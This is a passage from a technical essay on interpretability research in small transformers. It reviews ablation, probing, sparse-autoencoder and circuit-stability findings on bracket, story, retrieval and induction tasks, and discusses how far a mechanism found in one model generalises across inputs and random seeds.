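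However, the result depends on how the heads are classified. Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on the new strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings had switched to favouring violations. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy. The heads that one could have identified in advance therefore tended to support nesting, although some worked against it.

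An ablation on familiar strings alone would have shown very little. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and a model's drop in accuracy on them was only weakly correlated with its drop on new strings (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model can compensate when the input is familiar but become unreliable when it isn't. If so, an ablation that has no effect on the training windows is weak evidence that the component does nothing.

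Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million parameters, that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front starts with "Doesn't", while one that follows the sentence's structure moves the main auxiliary and starts with "Does". Both rules gave the same questions in training. Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary were more likely to follow the structure on new sentences, but ablating those heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore treat the suppression in the bracket models as proof that it can happen, not as a general rule.

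### A leftover rule that appears only on new input

Some of the bracket models followed neither rule on the new strings. Eighteen one-layer models answered true if the first bracket was opening and false if it was closing. About 55 per cent of the new strings start with a closing bracket, so these models scored about 55 per cent. From that score alone, they would appear to have partly learned the nesting rule.

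None of the models could have been using the first-bracket rule on familiar strings. That rule gives the right answer for every true string but only about half of the false ones, or roughly 75 per cent overall, and the models scored at least 99 per cent. They must have used another method on familiar strings, but on new ones their answers followed the first-bracket rule.

Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training. A model might learn it first because it is easy and often right, then learn to override it on the training distribution without removing it. Two observations support this. All eighteen models were trained without weight decay, which might have removed the rule. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had also passed through an earlier stage with the same score of about 55 per cent. The researchers confirmed at saved checkpoints that such models were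 nearly always judging by the first bracket.

Li and colleagues did not locate the components behind the rule, so it is still a hypothesis that the rule survives as a separate circuit. But the behaviour itself is clear. In a model that has memorised its windows, an earlier shortcut, such as predicting "miller" after every "old", could have no visible effect on the training text and still determine what the model predicts on a new page. That prediction would be easy to mistake for something the model had worked out from the new text.

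### Abilities that peak and then collapse

Structure can also disappear in the course of training. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained a transformer with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories, using five random seeds. They tested it throughout training on prompts for particular abilities. Most of the abilities that depend on word associations appeared at reproducible times and lasted. Of the eight that depend on sentence structure, three reached a peak between training steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every seed:

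| Ability | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb, such as "could" | 87% | 66% |
| Ordering adjectives | 89% | 64% |

To find out what had changed, Li and Sreedhar trained two more seeds and compared each model at its peak with its final state. For sentence endings, patching the residual stream pointed to the first three layers, with an effect of 38.3 percentage points in one seed and 23.3 in the other. The second effect had a z-score of 1.83, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Ablating heads one at a time then identified a single critical head in each seed. The two heads were different, but both were in the first layer.

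At the end of training, some heads had opposite effects on different tests. Removing one helped the model with one ability and hurt it with another, so the collapse doesn't seem to come simply from heads losing their function. Li and Sreedhar interpret the opposite effects as a sign that a head has taken on a new function. They checked only three combinations of head and seed, and describe the result as a source of hypotheses, limited to one small scale.

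A test score that rises and then falls also doesn't prove that a circuit ever formed. Early in training, a model may do well on a test of sentence endings only because it predicts a full stop in many places. Its score would then fall as its predictions became more specific, which may have happened with the story model. A simple control is to measure how often the model predicts a full stop where a sentence can't end. If that rate rises and falls with the test score, the early success was probably a frequency shortcut.

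Better evidence that models can lose a general method comes from synthetic tasks, where researchers know which strategies would work. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* used data on which a model could either learn from examples in its prompt or rely on facts stored in its weights. Models came to learn from the prompt, then switched to relying on stored facts while training loss kept falling. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a similar change in models that fit lines to examples. They began with something close to ridge regression, a general method, and later moved to a solution specialised to the training problems.

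In both experiments, as in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain models, something specific replaced the general method. Li and Sreedhar found where the sentence-ending ability was lost but do not claim to have fully explained why. It would help to know whether the model's loss on training sentences improved at the same time. If it did, stored continuations may have replaced the ability; otherwise, the collapse might be a side effect of learning something unrelated.

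### Readable variables that the layers did not compute

A probe can find a variable in a model's activations that the model's layers did nothing to produce. The clearest example is in a June 2026 forum post, whose author trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of data, including Othello games, Bach's music, routes through cities, flight records and mazes. The author relied heavily on an AI system for the implementation.

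In the route data, each token was a place, and the model had to predict the next one. 99.7 per cent of its predictions were adjacent to the current place. Probes could also read which square of a map grid the route had reached, even for places left out of the probes' training. They did 51 to 55 percentage points better than probes on an untrained model. Patching in activations from another route made the model's predictions fit that route's location, with an effect of 0.94 on the author's scale.

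About 0.74 of the probe's score of 0.94 was already present in the embeddings, before any attention head or MLP had run. Neighbouring places often occur together in routes, so training gives them similar vectors. A probe can then read roughly where a place is from its vector, whatever came before it in the route. The model had learned a map, but mostly by storing a location for each token rather than by working out where it was from the route.

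Patching at one depth correctly showed that the model used the location, but it couldn't show whether the layers computed it. That requires repeating the patch at every depth, starting with the embeddings. In the music model, by contrast, information about how each part moves from note to note rose sharply in the first layer, so that layer must have built it from the context. In the Othello model, the state of the board became gradually easier to read up to the fourth layer.

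The author also trained control models on two kinds of shuffled data. One shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which keeps the same tokens together but destroys their order. The other shuffled tokens across the whole dataset, which also destroys information about which tokens occur together. A probe or patching result that persists after the first kind of shuffling doesn't depend on order. For flight records, where the variable was whether a plane was climbing, cruising or descending, the patching effect was 0.47 on real data, 0.31 after shuffling within sequences and zero after shuffling across the dataset. About two-thirds of the effect therefore didn't depend on the order of events.

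An untrained model is a different control, which shows how much a probe can recover from the input tokens and the architecture alone. Neither control replaces the other, because an untrained model has no learned embeddings and so would not reproduce the map of the city.

Before training two of the models, the author also made predictions, which are published in a repository with dated records. The hypothesis was that a variable is readable from the residual stream exactly when the model needs it to predict the next token. In a maze, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal but not on the starting cell. The author therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on a trained model than on an untrained one. The probe's accuracy was 0.05 on the untrained model and 0.20 on the trained one, a difference of 0.152 before rounding.

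The author then revised the hypothesis to allow that attention may copy tokens from distinctive positions, such as the start of a sequence, into later positions whether or not they are useful. In the next test, on records of requests to a web server, a probe could read the size category of the first request, as the revised hypothesis predicted. But it could also read how many large responses the server had sent so far. The author had predicted that it could not, because this count requires adding up earlier responses and seemed unnecessary for predicting the next token. The advantage over an untrained model was 0.29, and 0.22 after controlling for position in the sequence.

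The second failure is harder to interpret because a running count might help predict the next token in real server records in ways nobody has noticed. In a maze, one can show that the starting cell is irrelevant. The post also has weaker evidence that the maze and server models learned their tasks than it has for the other models. Even so, the maze result is enough to show that a readable variable needn't be useful.

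*toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, another forum post, reports a similar result on data from hidden Markov models, where the author could prove which information was no longer useful for prediction. A small transformer kept such information in its residual stream until the author limited its capacity enough, and then it dropped the oldest information first. In a model with plenty of spare capacity, like the story model, a probe is therefore especially likely to find variables that do nothing.

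### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

Some measures of structure give high scores on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking activations into interpretable parts, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with a very wide hidden layer that learns to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few hidden units at a time. Here the hidden layer was 64 times the model's width, and 32 of its units could be active at once.

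To judge whether a unit is interpretable, researchers usually show a language model some text on which the unit is active and ask it to explain what the unit responds to. They then test whether a language model can use that explanation to recognise where the unit is active in other examples. A unit that responds to words for kitchen equipment should score well, and a unit with no pattern should score near chance.

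Heap and colleagues applied the procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to several randomised copies. In one copy, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. They also tested the models' initial weights from before training. In many settings, the random networks' units got scores similar to those of the trained models.

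The score did fall to about chance in a further control, where each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. This suggests why random networks do so well. If "kettle" always has the same embedding, its vector can remain recognisable after passing through random layers, and a unit that responds only to "kettle" is easy to explain. Some simple mathematics shows how such structure can survive. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of a few active features $z$, each with its own direction in the matrix $D$, plus noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

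$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

which is again a sum of the same few features, with new directions and new noise. In toy experiments, a random MLP even made data look more sparse than before. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains the result in full transformers.

One of their measures, how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate the trained and random networks. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In the random networks, units at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

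Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference between trained and random networks in their smallest models, and they cite earlier work in which the scores separated trained and random one-layer transformers well. It is still worth checking a new model by randomising its weights and repeating the analysis, which takes little compute. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained model. They do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

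The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random seed, which is another reason not to treat each unit as a variable that the model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and got different sets of features from the same language model. In one case with 131,000 units, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds.

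### One attention pattern, several algorithms

Reading an algorithm from attention patterns is risky even in a model that solves its task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next bracket in strings with several bracket types. They proved that a two-layer transformer can do this at any length while attending equally to everything. It need not use the obvious method of attending to the latest unmatched opening bracket, as the second layer did in Friedman and colleagues' model.

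This works because the vectors for matching brackets can cancel. With uniform attention, the second layer averages a vector for each bracket so far. In "( [ ]", if the vectors for "[" and "]" are exact opposites, they add up to zero, and the average contains only the vectors for "(" and the start-of-string marker. If each depth also has its own vectors, an MLP can identify the most recent unclosed bracket from the average. A rescaling step compensates for the average shrinking as the string gets longer.

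Wen and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the first layer, cancellation is necessary for perfect predictions at every length. Let $v$ be the sum of the vectors for a string, and let $s$ be what one extra matched pair adds to it. If we insert $\beta$ such pairs, the rescaled result is

$$\frac{v + \beta s}{\lVert v + \beta s \rVert} \;\to\; \frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert} \qquad \text{as } \beta \to \infty$$

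unless $s$ is zero. The original string's contribution then vanishes, and with it the information about which bracket is still open. So the matched pairs have to cancel, but many different attention patterns allow this.

Ordinary training produced many of these attention patterns. Two-layer models with one head per layer, trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, all reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most did not attend to the latest unmatched bracket. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. The trained models' patterns were therefore not much more alike than random ones.

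These models hadn't fully learned the general rule. Their accuracy was well below perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and was lower in models whose matched pairs cancelled less well. When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty that encouraged cancellation, accuracy on long strings improved. How well the pairs cancelled therefore predicted generalisation better than whether the attention looked sensible.

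A second proof, by Wen and colleagues, shows that one can approximate any given transformer by taking a random one that is wider and four times as deep, and setting some of its weights to zero. It follows that two transformers can compute different things and still have an identical weight matrix, so no single matrix can show what the whole network does. Wen and colleagues point out that this objection doesn't apply to work that traces how the parts of a model interact. The proof also doesn't mean that a random network already performs the task, because someone still has to choose the right weights to remove.

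### Forecasting from signs that may not be causes

Li and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion from their bracket models. They argue that one reason to study a model's internals is to predict its behaviour on new input, and that an internal sign can help with this whether or not it causes the behaviour. They compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers. In their view, an ablation tests whether the sign causes the behaviour, and treating that as the only test of understanding would discard useful information.

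They checked the forecasts on models they had not used to fit the predictors. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Random held-out models | Models with a held-out depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
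| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a random split, the training settings gave better forecasts than the attention patterns. The one-layer models were especially easy to forecast from their settings because they never nest. For settings the predictor had not seen, the attention patterns were more useful, and the training settings were hardly better than guessing. So the heads carry information about a model that its settings don't, though at 0.73 the forecast is far from certain.

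This is a good reason to record local structure even when an ablation finds no effect, but it doesn't make the structure part of a circuit. A stable correlation is enough for forecasting, but changing a model's behaviour requires knowing what the structure does. For example, someone who wanted a bracket model to nest more reliably might reasonably try to strengthen its hierarchical heads. If those heads are sign-matching on new strings, strengthening them would probably make nesting less reliable.

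The correlation also depends on how common nesting is among the models studied. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the two- and three-layer models had followed the nesting rule. To match the reported figures, 68 per cent of those models and about 3 per cent of the rest would need to have hierarchical heads. If the same rates held in a population where only one model in twenty follows the rule, the share of models with such a head that follow it would drop from 96 to about 56 per cent.

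Nobody has such a population for the story model. To use its weak attention patterns as a forecast, a researcher would have to train many similar models on different stories, test which can copy on repeated random tokens, and check whether the patterns are more common in the ones that can. Running that copying test on the original model would be much quicker.

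## Whether a mechanism stays the same across seeds and inputs

A researcher might train the same model twice, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and find an induction head in only one of the two. The meaning of this result depends on which kind of stability the researcher is asking about.

| What varies | What stays the same | What agreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| the inputs | one trained model | the model handles these inputs in the same way |
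| the seed | the data, architecture and settings | a finding about one model probably applies to others trained the same way |
| the checkpoint | one training run | a finding from one moment in training holds at others |

Only stability across inputs is direct evidence about whether a model has learned a general rule. Two models can follow the same rule with different attention heads, or store passages from the same training story in the same way, so agreement between seeds or checkpoints mainly shows how far a finding about one set of weights applies to others.

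### Comparing circuits across inputs

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divides a task into subtasks, such as sums grouped by their number of digits, and measures how similar a model's circuits are from one subtask to another. For each connection $e$ between two components, the importance in subtask $s$ is

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

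where $L$ measures error and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that connection ablated. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit, because it grades every connection instead of sorting them into those inside the circuit and those outside.

To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the connections by importance in each and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, $K$. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

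$$\inf_{S \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is one way of dividing the task, $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of divisions under study, and $s$ and $s'$ are two subtasks drawn at random according to how common they are. The infimum means the model has to pass on the least favourable division.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. Suppose ablating heads 2.1, 1.1, 2.2 and 1.2 lowers a model's score by 3, 2, 1 and 0 logits on short prompts, and by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on long ones. $K$ is 1, although the effects are only a tenth as large on long prompts. If only the top two heads swapped ranks, $K$ would drop to 0.8.

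The average also includes cases where both draws are the same subtask, which always gives a $K$ of 1. With two equally common subtasks this happens half the time, so even unrelated circuits would score about 0.5. Reporting the correlations between different subtasks separately is safer.

Stability across inputs is evidence of a general rule only if the comparison includes inputs that were absent from training and that the model gets right. A model that retrieves every stored answer through the same components would also be very stable across its training windows. Gibson and colleagues' memorising circuit, for example, uses one procedure for all the training chains.

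### Addition and Boolean logic

Sun applied the measure to gemma-2-2b, a language model with 2 billion parameters and over 79,000 connections, and estimated the effects from gradients. Each of the two numbers to be added had one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. Grouping subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families: sums where the two numbers have the same length, where their lengths differ by one, where the first is longer, where the second is longer, and where the second has a single digit.

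A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition should do equally well on 12 + 34567 and 34567 + 12. Gemma did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 per cent. Its accuracy also dropped steeply from sums of two six-digit numbers to sums of a six-digit and a seven-digit number, which belong to different families. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

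Sun concludes that the model does not treat the two orders alike or build long sums out of short ones. The accuracy figures support this better than the circuits do. The number of families depends on the threshold, since 0.4 gives a single family and a value near 1 puts every subtask in its own. An exponential curve fits the smooth decline within families almost perfectly, but the curve has three adjustable parameters and the family of equally long numbers has only eight subtasks.

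Different circuits can also carry out the same procedure. If one number is shorter, the digits in the same column are a different distance apart, so even a correct method might use different heads to bring them together. Sun accepts that the measure can't detect this, but argues that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms is still preferable.

The Boolean experiments on the model phi-1.5 show why a circuit should sometimes change with the input. In expressions that contain only "not", brackets never change the answer, but phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40 per cent. Brackets can change the answer once an expression also contains "and". For example, "not True and False" is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. Phi-1.5 also used different circuits with and without brackets in these expressions, as it should,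 and its accuracy stayed about the same.

A circuit should stay the same across inputs that the rule treats alike. An induction head should work the same way for "old kettle" and "old lantern", but it need not when the current word hasn't occurred earlier in the input.

Some apparent instability comes from the search for the circuit rather than the model. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), the circuits that current search methods find depend heavily on the examples used and often fail on a different distribution. The paper's method keeps only components that would provably still be selected after small edits to the set of examples. For images of African crocodiles, it kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out neurons that respond to birds.

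A simple control is to split one subtask's examples into two random sets and compare the circuits found on each. The correlation between the circuits shows how much agreement to expect when the task stays the same.

### Using a known mechanism to predict correct answers

If a model relies on a particular mechanism to answer correctly, its answers should be less reliable on inputs where that mechanism fails. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* to predict which of a model's answers to unfamiliar prompts would be correct. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

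In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The causal variables are whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use interventions on familiar prompts to find the part of the residual stream that holds a variable.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and store the value of that part.
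3. Patch the stored value into several familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly.
4. Work out from the model's answer to the new prompt what the patched prompts should now produce, and measure how closely the model's output agrees. Close agreement predicts that the answer to the new prompt is correct.

None of these steps requires knowing the right answer to the new prompt. Huang, Tao and colleagues compared the method with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. As in the forecasts for the bracket models, each score is the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The unfamiliar prompts gave prices in a different currency format.

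| Method | Familiar prompts | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation, scored on the first tokens | 0.790 | 0.624 |
| Counterfactual simulation, scored on the answer itself | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of these methods on familiar prompts, but after the change it did no better than the model's confidence. It had presumably learned signs that go with correct answers in only one format. Counterfactual simulation held up much better, but only when the researchers specified which part of the output counted as the answer.

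The five tasks also included completing sentences about Mary and John, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following instructions. Of ten kinds of change, such as misspellings, rephrasing and translation, counterfactual simulation did best on eight, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. It had less of an advantage where the researchers knew little about the mechanism. On familiar multiple-choice questions, where they knew only the format, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810.

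Some variables in early layers had strong effects on the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang, Tao and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. Similarly, finding that a previous-token head works on new input would be weak evidence that the induction head after it also works.

This is evidence that causal variables found on familiar data can remain informative on new data. It doesn't show that the mechanism is general, because the method works partly by detecting where the mechanism fails. The method would also be of little use for the story model, which gave only three correct answers on the test set.

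### Six models trained on the same retrieval task

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, the source of the story experiment, mainly concerns six small models trained to retrieve a word from their prompt. A typical prompt is

`Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo`

and the answer is "cedar". There are 16 names and 16 values, which allow about 34 million prompts with three pairs. The models saw 30,000 of these, and none of the test prompts appeared in training, so stored answers would have been almost no help.

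Three runs, with seeds 0 to 2, used three-pair prompts throughout. The other three followed a curriculum, with two pairs for the first 30 epochs, a mixture for the next 30, and three pairs from then on. After 150 epochs, all six models had a test accuracy of 100 per cent, and an accuracy of between 98 and 100 per cent on prompts with four pairs.

The table gives the epoch at which each score first crossed its threshold. The threshold for behaviour was a validation accuracy of 0.9. The internal scores had to reach 0.85 overall and at least 0.75 in every family of test cases. "Matching" is a faithfulness score for the variable that represents which pair matches the query.

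| Run | Behaviour | Copying | Routing | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, seed 0 | 28 | 31 | 114 | 99 |
| Curriculum, seed 1 | 15 | 36 | 31 | 122 |
| Curriculum, seed 2 | 37 | 62 | never | 40 |
| No curriculum, seed 0 | 12 | 93 | 122 | 57 |
| No curriculum, seed 1 | 17 | 1 | 17 | never |
| No curriculum, seed 2 | 20 | 17 | 131 | never |

Without a curriculum, the model with seed 1 passed the copying threshold at epoch 1 but could not do the task until epoch 17. A head can pass on whatever it attends to long before it attends to the right place. With seed 0, the model could do the task by epoch 12, but its routing score didn't cross the threshold until epoch 122. With seed 2 and a curriculum, the routing score never crossed the threshold, although the model answered every test prompt correctly.

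In five of the six runs, using the routing score to tell when the model learned to retrieve would have given a date at least 16 epochs too late or no date at all. The score might have seemed reliable from an earlier pilot run alone, where it rose from 0.42 to 0.85 between epochs 23 and 28 while validation accuracy rose from 39 to 92 per cent.

The author believes that the models with late routing scores already had a working retrieval process, which became cleaner with further training. Two heads may instead have shared the retrieval at first, or the models may have begun with a different method and later replaced it. Ablating the heads at epochs 12, 60 and 122 and comparing the effects would help distinguish these explanations.

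The epochs also depend on how the author measured them. Moving the routing threshold to 0.80 or 0.90 hardly changed the results, but the author did not vary the extra requirement of 0.75 in every family, which may account for some of the delays. That requirement probably explains why one model has no routing date, since its final routing score of 0.919 was above even the 0.90 threshold. The late dates are approximate because the saved checkpoints were about eight epochs apart by then.

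Matching was the hardest part to find. Interventions showed that the models used this variable in four of the six runs, but a probe never read it well enough to pass the threshold. The maze model showed the reverse, since a probe could read a variable that the model did not need. The intervention score for matching passed its threshold in all three runs with a curriculum and in only one of the three without. If the curriculum made no difference, four successes would still favour it at least this strongly one time in five.

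### Whether the recurring role had any alternative

In all six final models, the heads with the highest routing and copying scores were in layer 2. The author therefore describes the stable result as a role, layer-2 retrieval, rather than a particular head. But the head whose ablation had the largest effect was in layer 1 in five runs and in layer 2 in the other.

Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. The numbering of heads within a layer is therefore arbitrary, so it doesn't matter that the main routing head was head 2.1 in four runs and head 2.2 in two. The critical heads in Li and Sreedhar's two models, both in the first layer, may also differ only in numbering. A more informative difference is that one retrieval model routed mainly with one layer-2 head and copied mainly with the other, while in the other five models the same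 head scored highest for both routing and copying.

The recurrence of the layer-2 role may not mean much either, because the architecture is a good explanation for it. The model first has to connect each value with its name, then find the name in the query and copy the value. If this takes two attention steps, a two-layer model has to finish in layer 2. Any two-layer model that solved the task this way would show the same role, whatever its seed. Luck is a poor explanation, since a top routing head that was equally likely to be any of the four would be in layer 2 in all six runs only one time in 64.

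The author acknowledges this problem and does not claim that larger models would be organised the same way. A better test would use a model where the circuit could form in more places.

### Three possible places for an induction head

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary induction in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, using a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the circuit can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three versions solve the task.

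Researchers trained several thousand models, varying the starting strength of two connections, one that lets layer 2 match on the output of layer 1 and one that lets layer 3 match on the output of layer 2. To identify the winning circuit in each model, they kept only one circuit at a time and chose the one that gave the lowest loss. The starting strengths determined which circuit won, and in places a small change switched the winner.

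The winner wasn't always the circuit with the strongest start:

| Winning circuit | Starting strengths that favoured it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | a strong connection from layer 2 to layer 3 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | a strong connection from layer 1 to layer 2, which this circuit doesn't use |
| Layers 1 and 2 | both connections strong, although this circuit uses only the one from layer 1 to layer 2 |

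Musat and colleagues suggest that the two circuits that start in layer 1 help each other, because they share a previous-token head. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. A strong connection from layer 2 to layer 3 may therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by holding back the one in layers 1 and 3.

The models were heavily simplified. They had no MLPs, and after every update the researchers removed any weight change outside seven chosen directions, all of which belonged to one of the three circuits. The experiment shows that the seed can determine where a general mechanism forms, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. All three circuits follow the same rule, so a researcher who found them in different models would be wrong to count the difference as evidence against a general mechanism.

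Attention heads also vary across seeds in ordinary training on text. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of their models with two, four or eight layers. They avoided the numbering problem by comparing each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. Weight decay, which the six retrieval runs did not use, made heads considerably more alike across seeds.

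In deeper layers, the heads that varied most tended to have more influence than others in the same layer, so a head's failure to recur isn't enough reason to dismiss it. These comparisons cover only attention patterns, and Wen and colleagues' bracket models show that very different patterns can support the same predictions.

### When every seed fails

If ten story models with different seeds all failed to copy repeated random tokens, the likely cause would be something they share, such as the text. Musat and colleagues derive one way this could happen in an idealised two-layer model. Some tokens are common and usually have the same partner after them, which the model can store. Others are so rare that only an induction head can predict what follows. Once the model has stored the common pairs, the average gradient that builds the induction head shrinks by a factor of about

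$$f_r + (1 - f_r)f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of predictions that follow a rare token and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 10 per cent, the factor is 0.19. The stored pairs already predict the other 81 per cent of cases correctly, so those cases do almost nothing to build the induction head.

When a model trains on a short story repeated 150 times, stored passages can eventually predict nearly every token, so the factor might become very small. This extrapolates from a result about stored pairs to longer passages, but it suggests changing the data before trying more seeds.

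### What a claim of a general mechanism needs

A mechanism in a particular model is general only if it stays the same across inputs. The same components should produce the right answers across the inputs the rule covers, including ones absent from training, and intervening on those components should have the same effect throughout. The mechanism doesn't need to appear in other seeds, so a model that copies any repeated token through an induction head has that mechanism even if 99 retrained copies do not.

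To claim that a training method produces such a mechanism, a researcher needs to test other seeds, usually more than a few. All six retrieval runs succeeded, but a method that worked only 61 per cent of the time would still succeed six times in a row about one time in twenty. It is enough for the same role to recur in each model, as long as the researcher tests each model on new inputs.

Each model needs its own test because generalisation can vary between seeds. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits while also learning related, easier tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. Across five seeds with the same data, some models could then add numbers of 17 to 32 digits and others could not. Accuracy on these longer sums also rose and fell sharply during training, while accuracy on sums of up to 16 digits improved quickly and stayed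 high. A result on longer inputs therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested.
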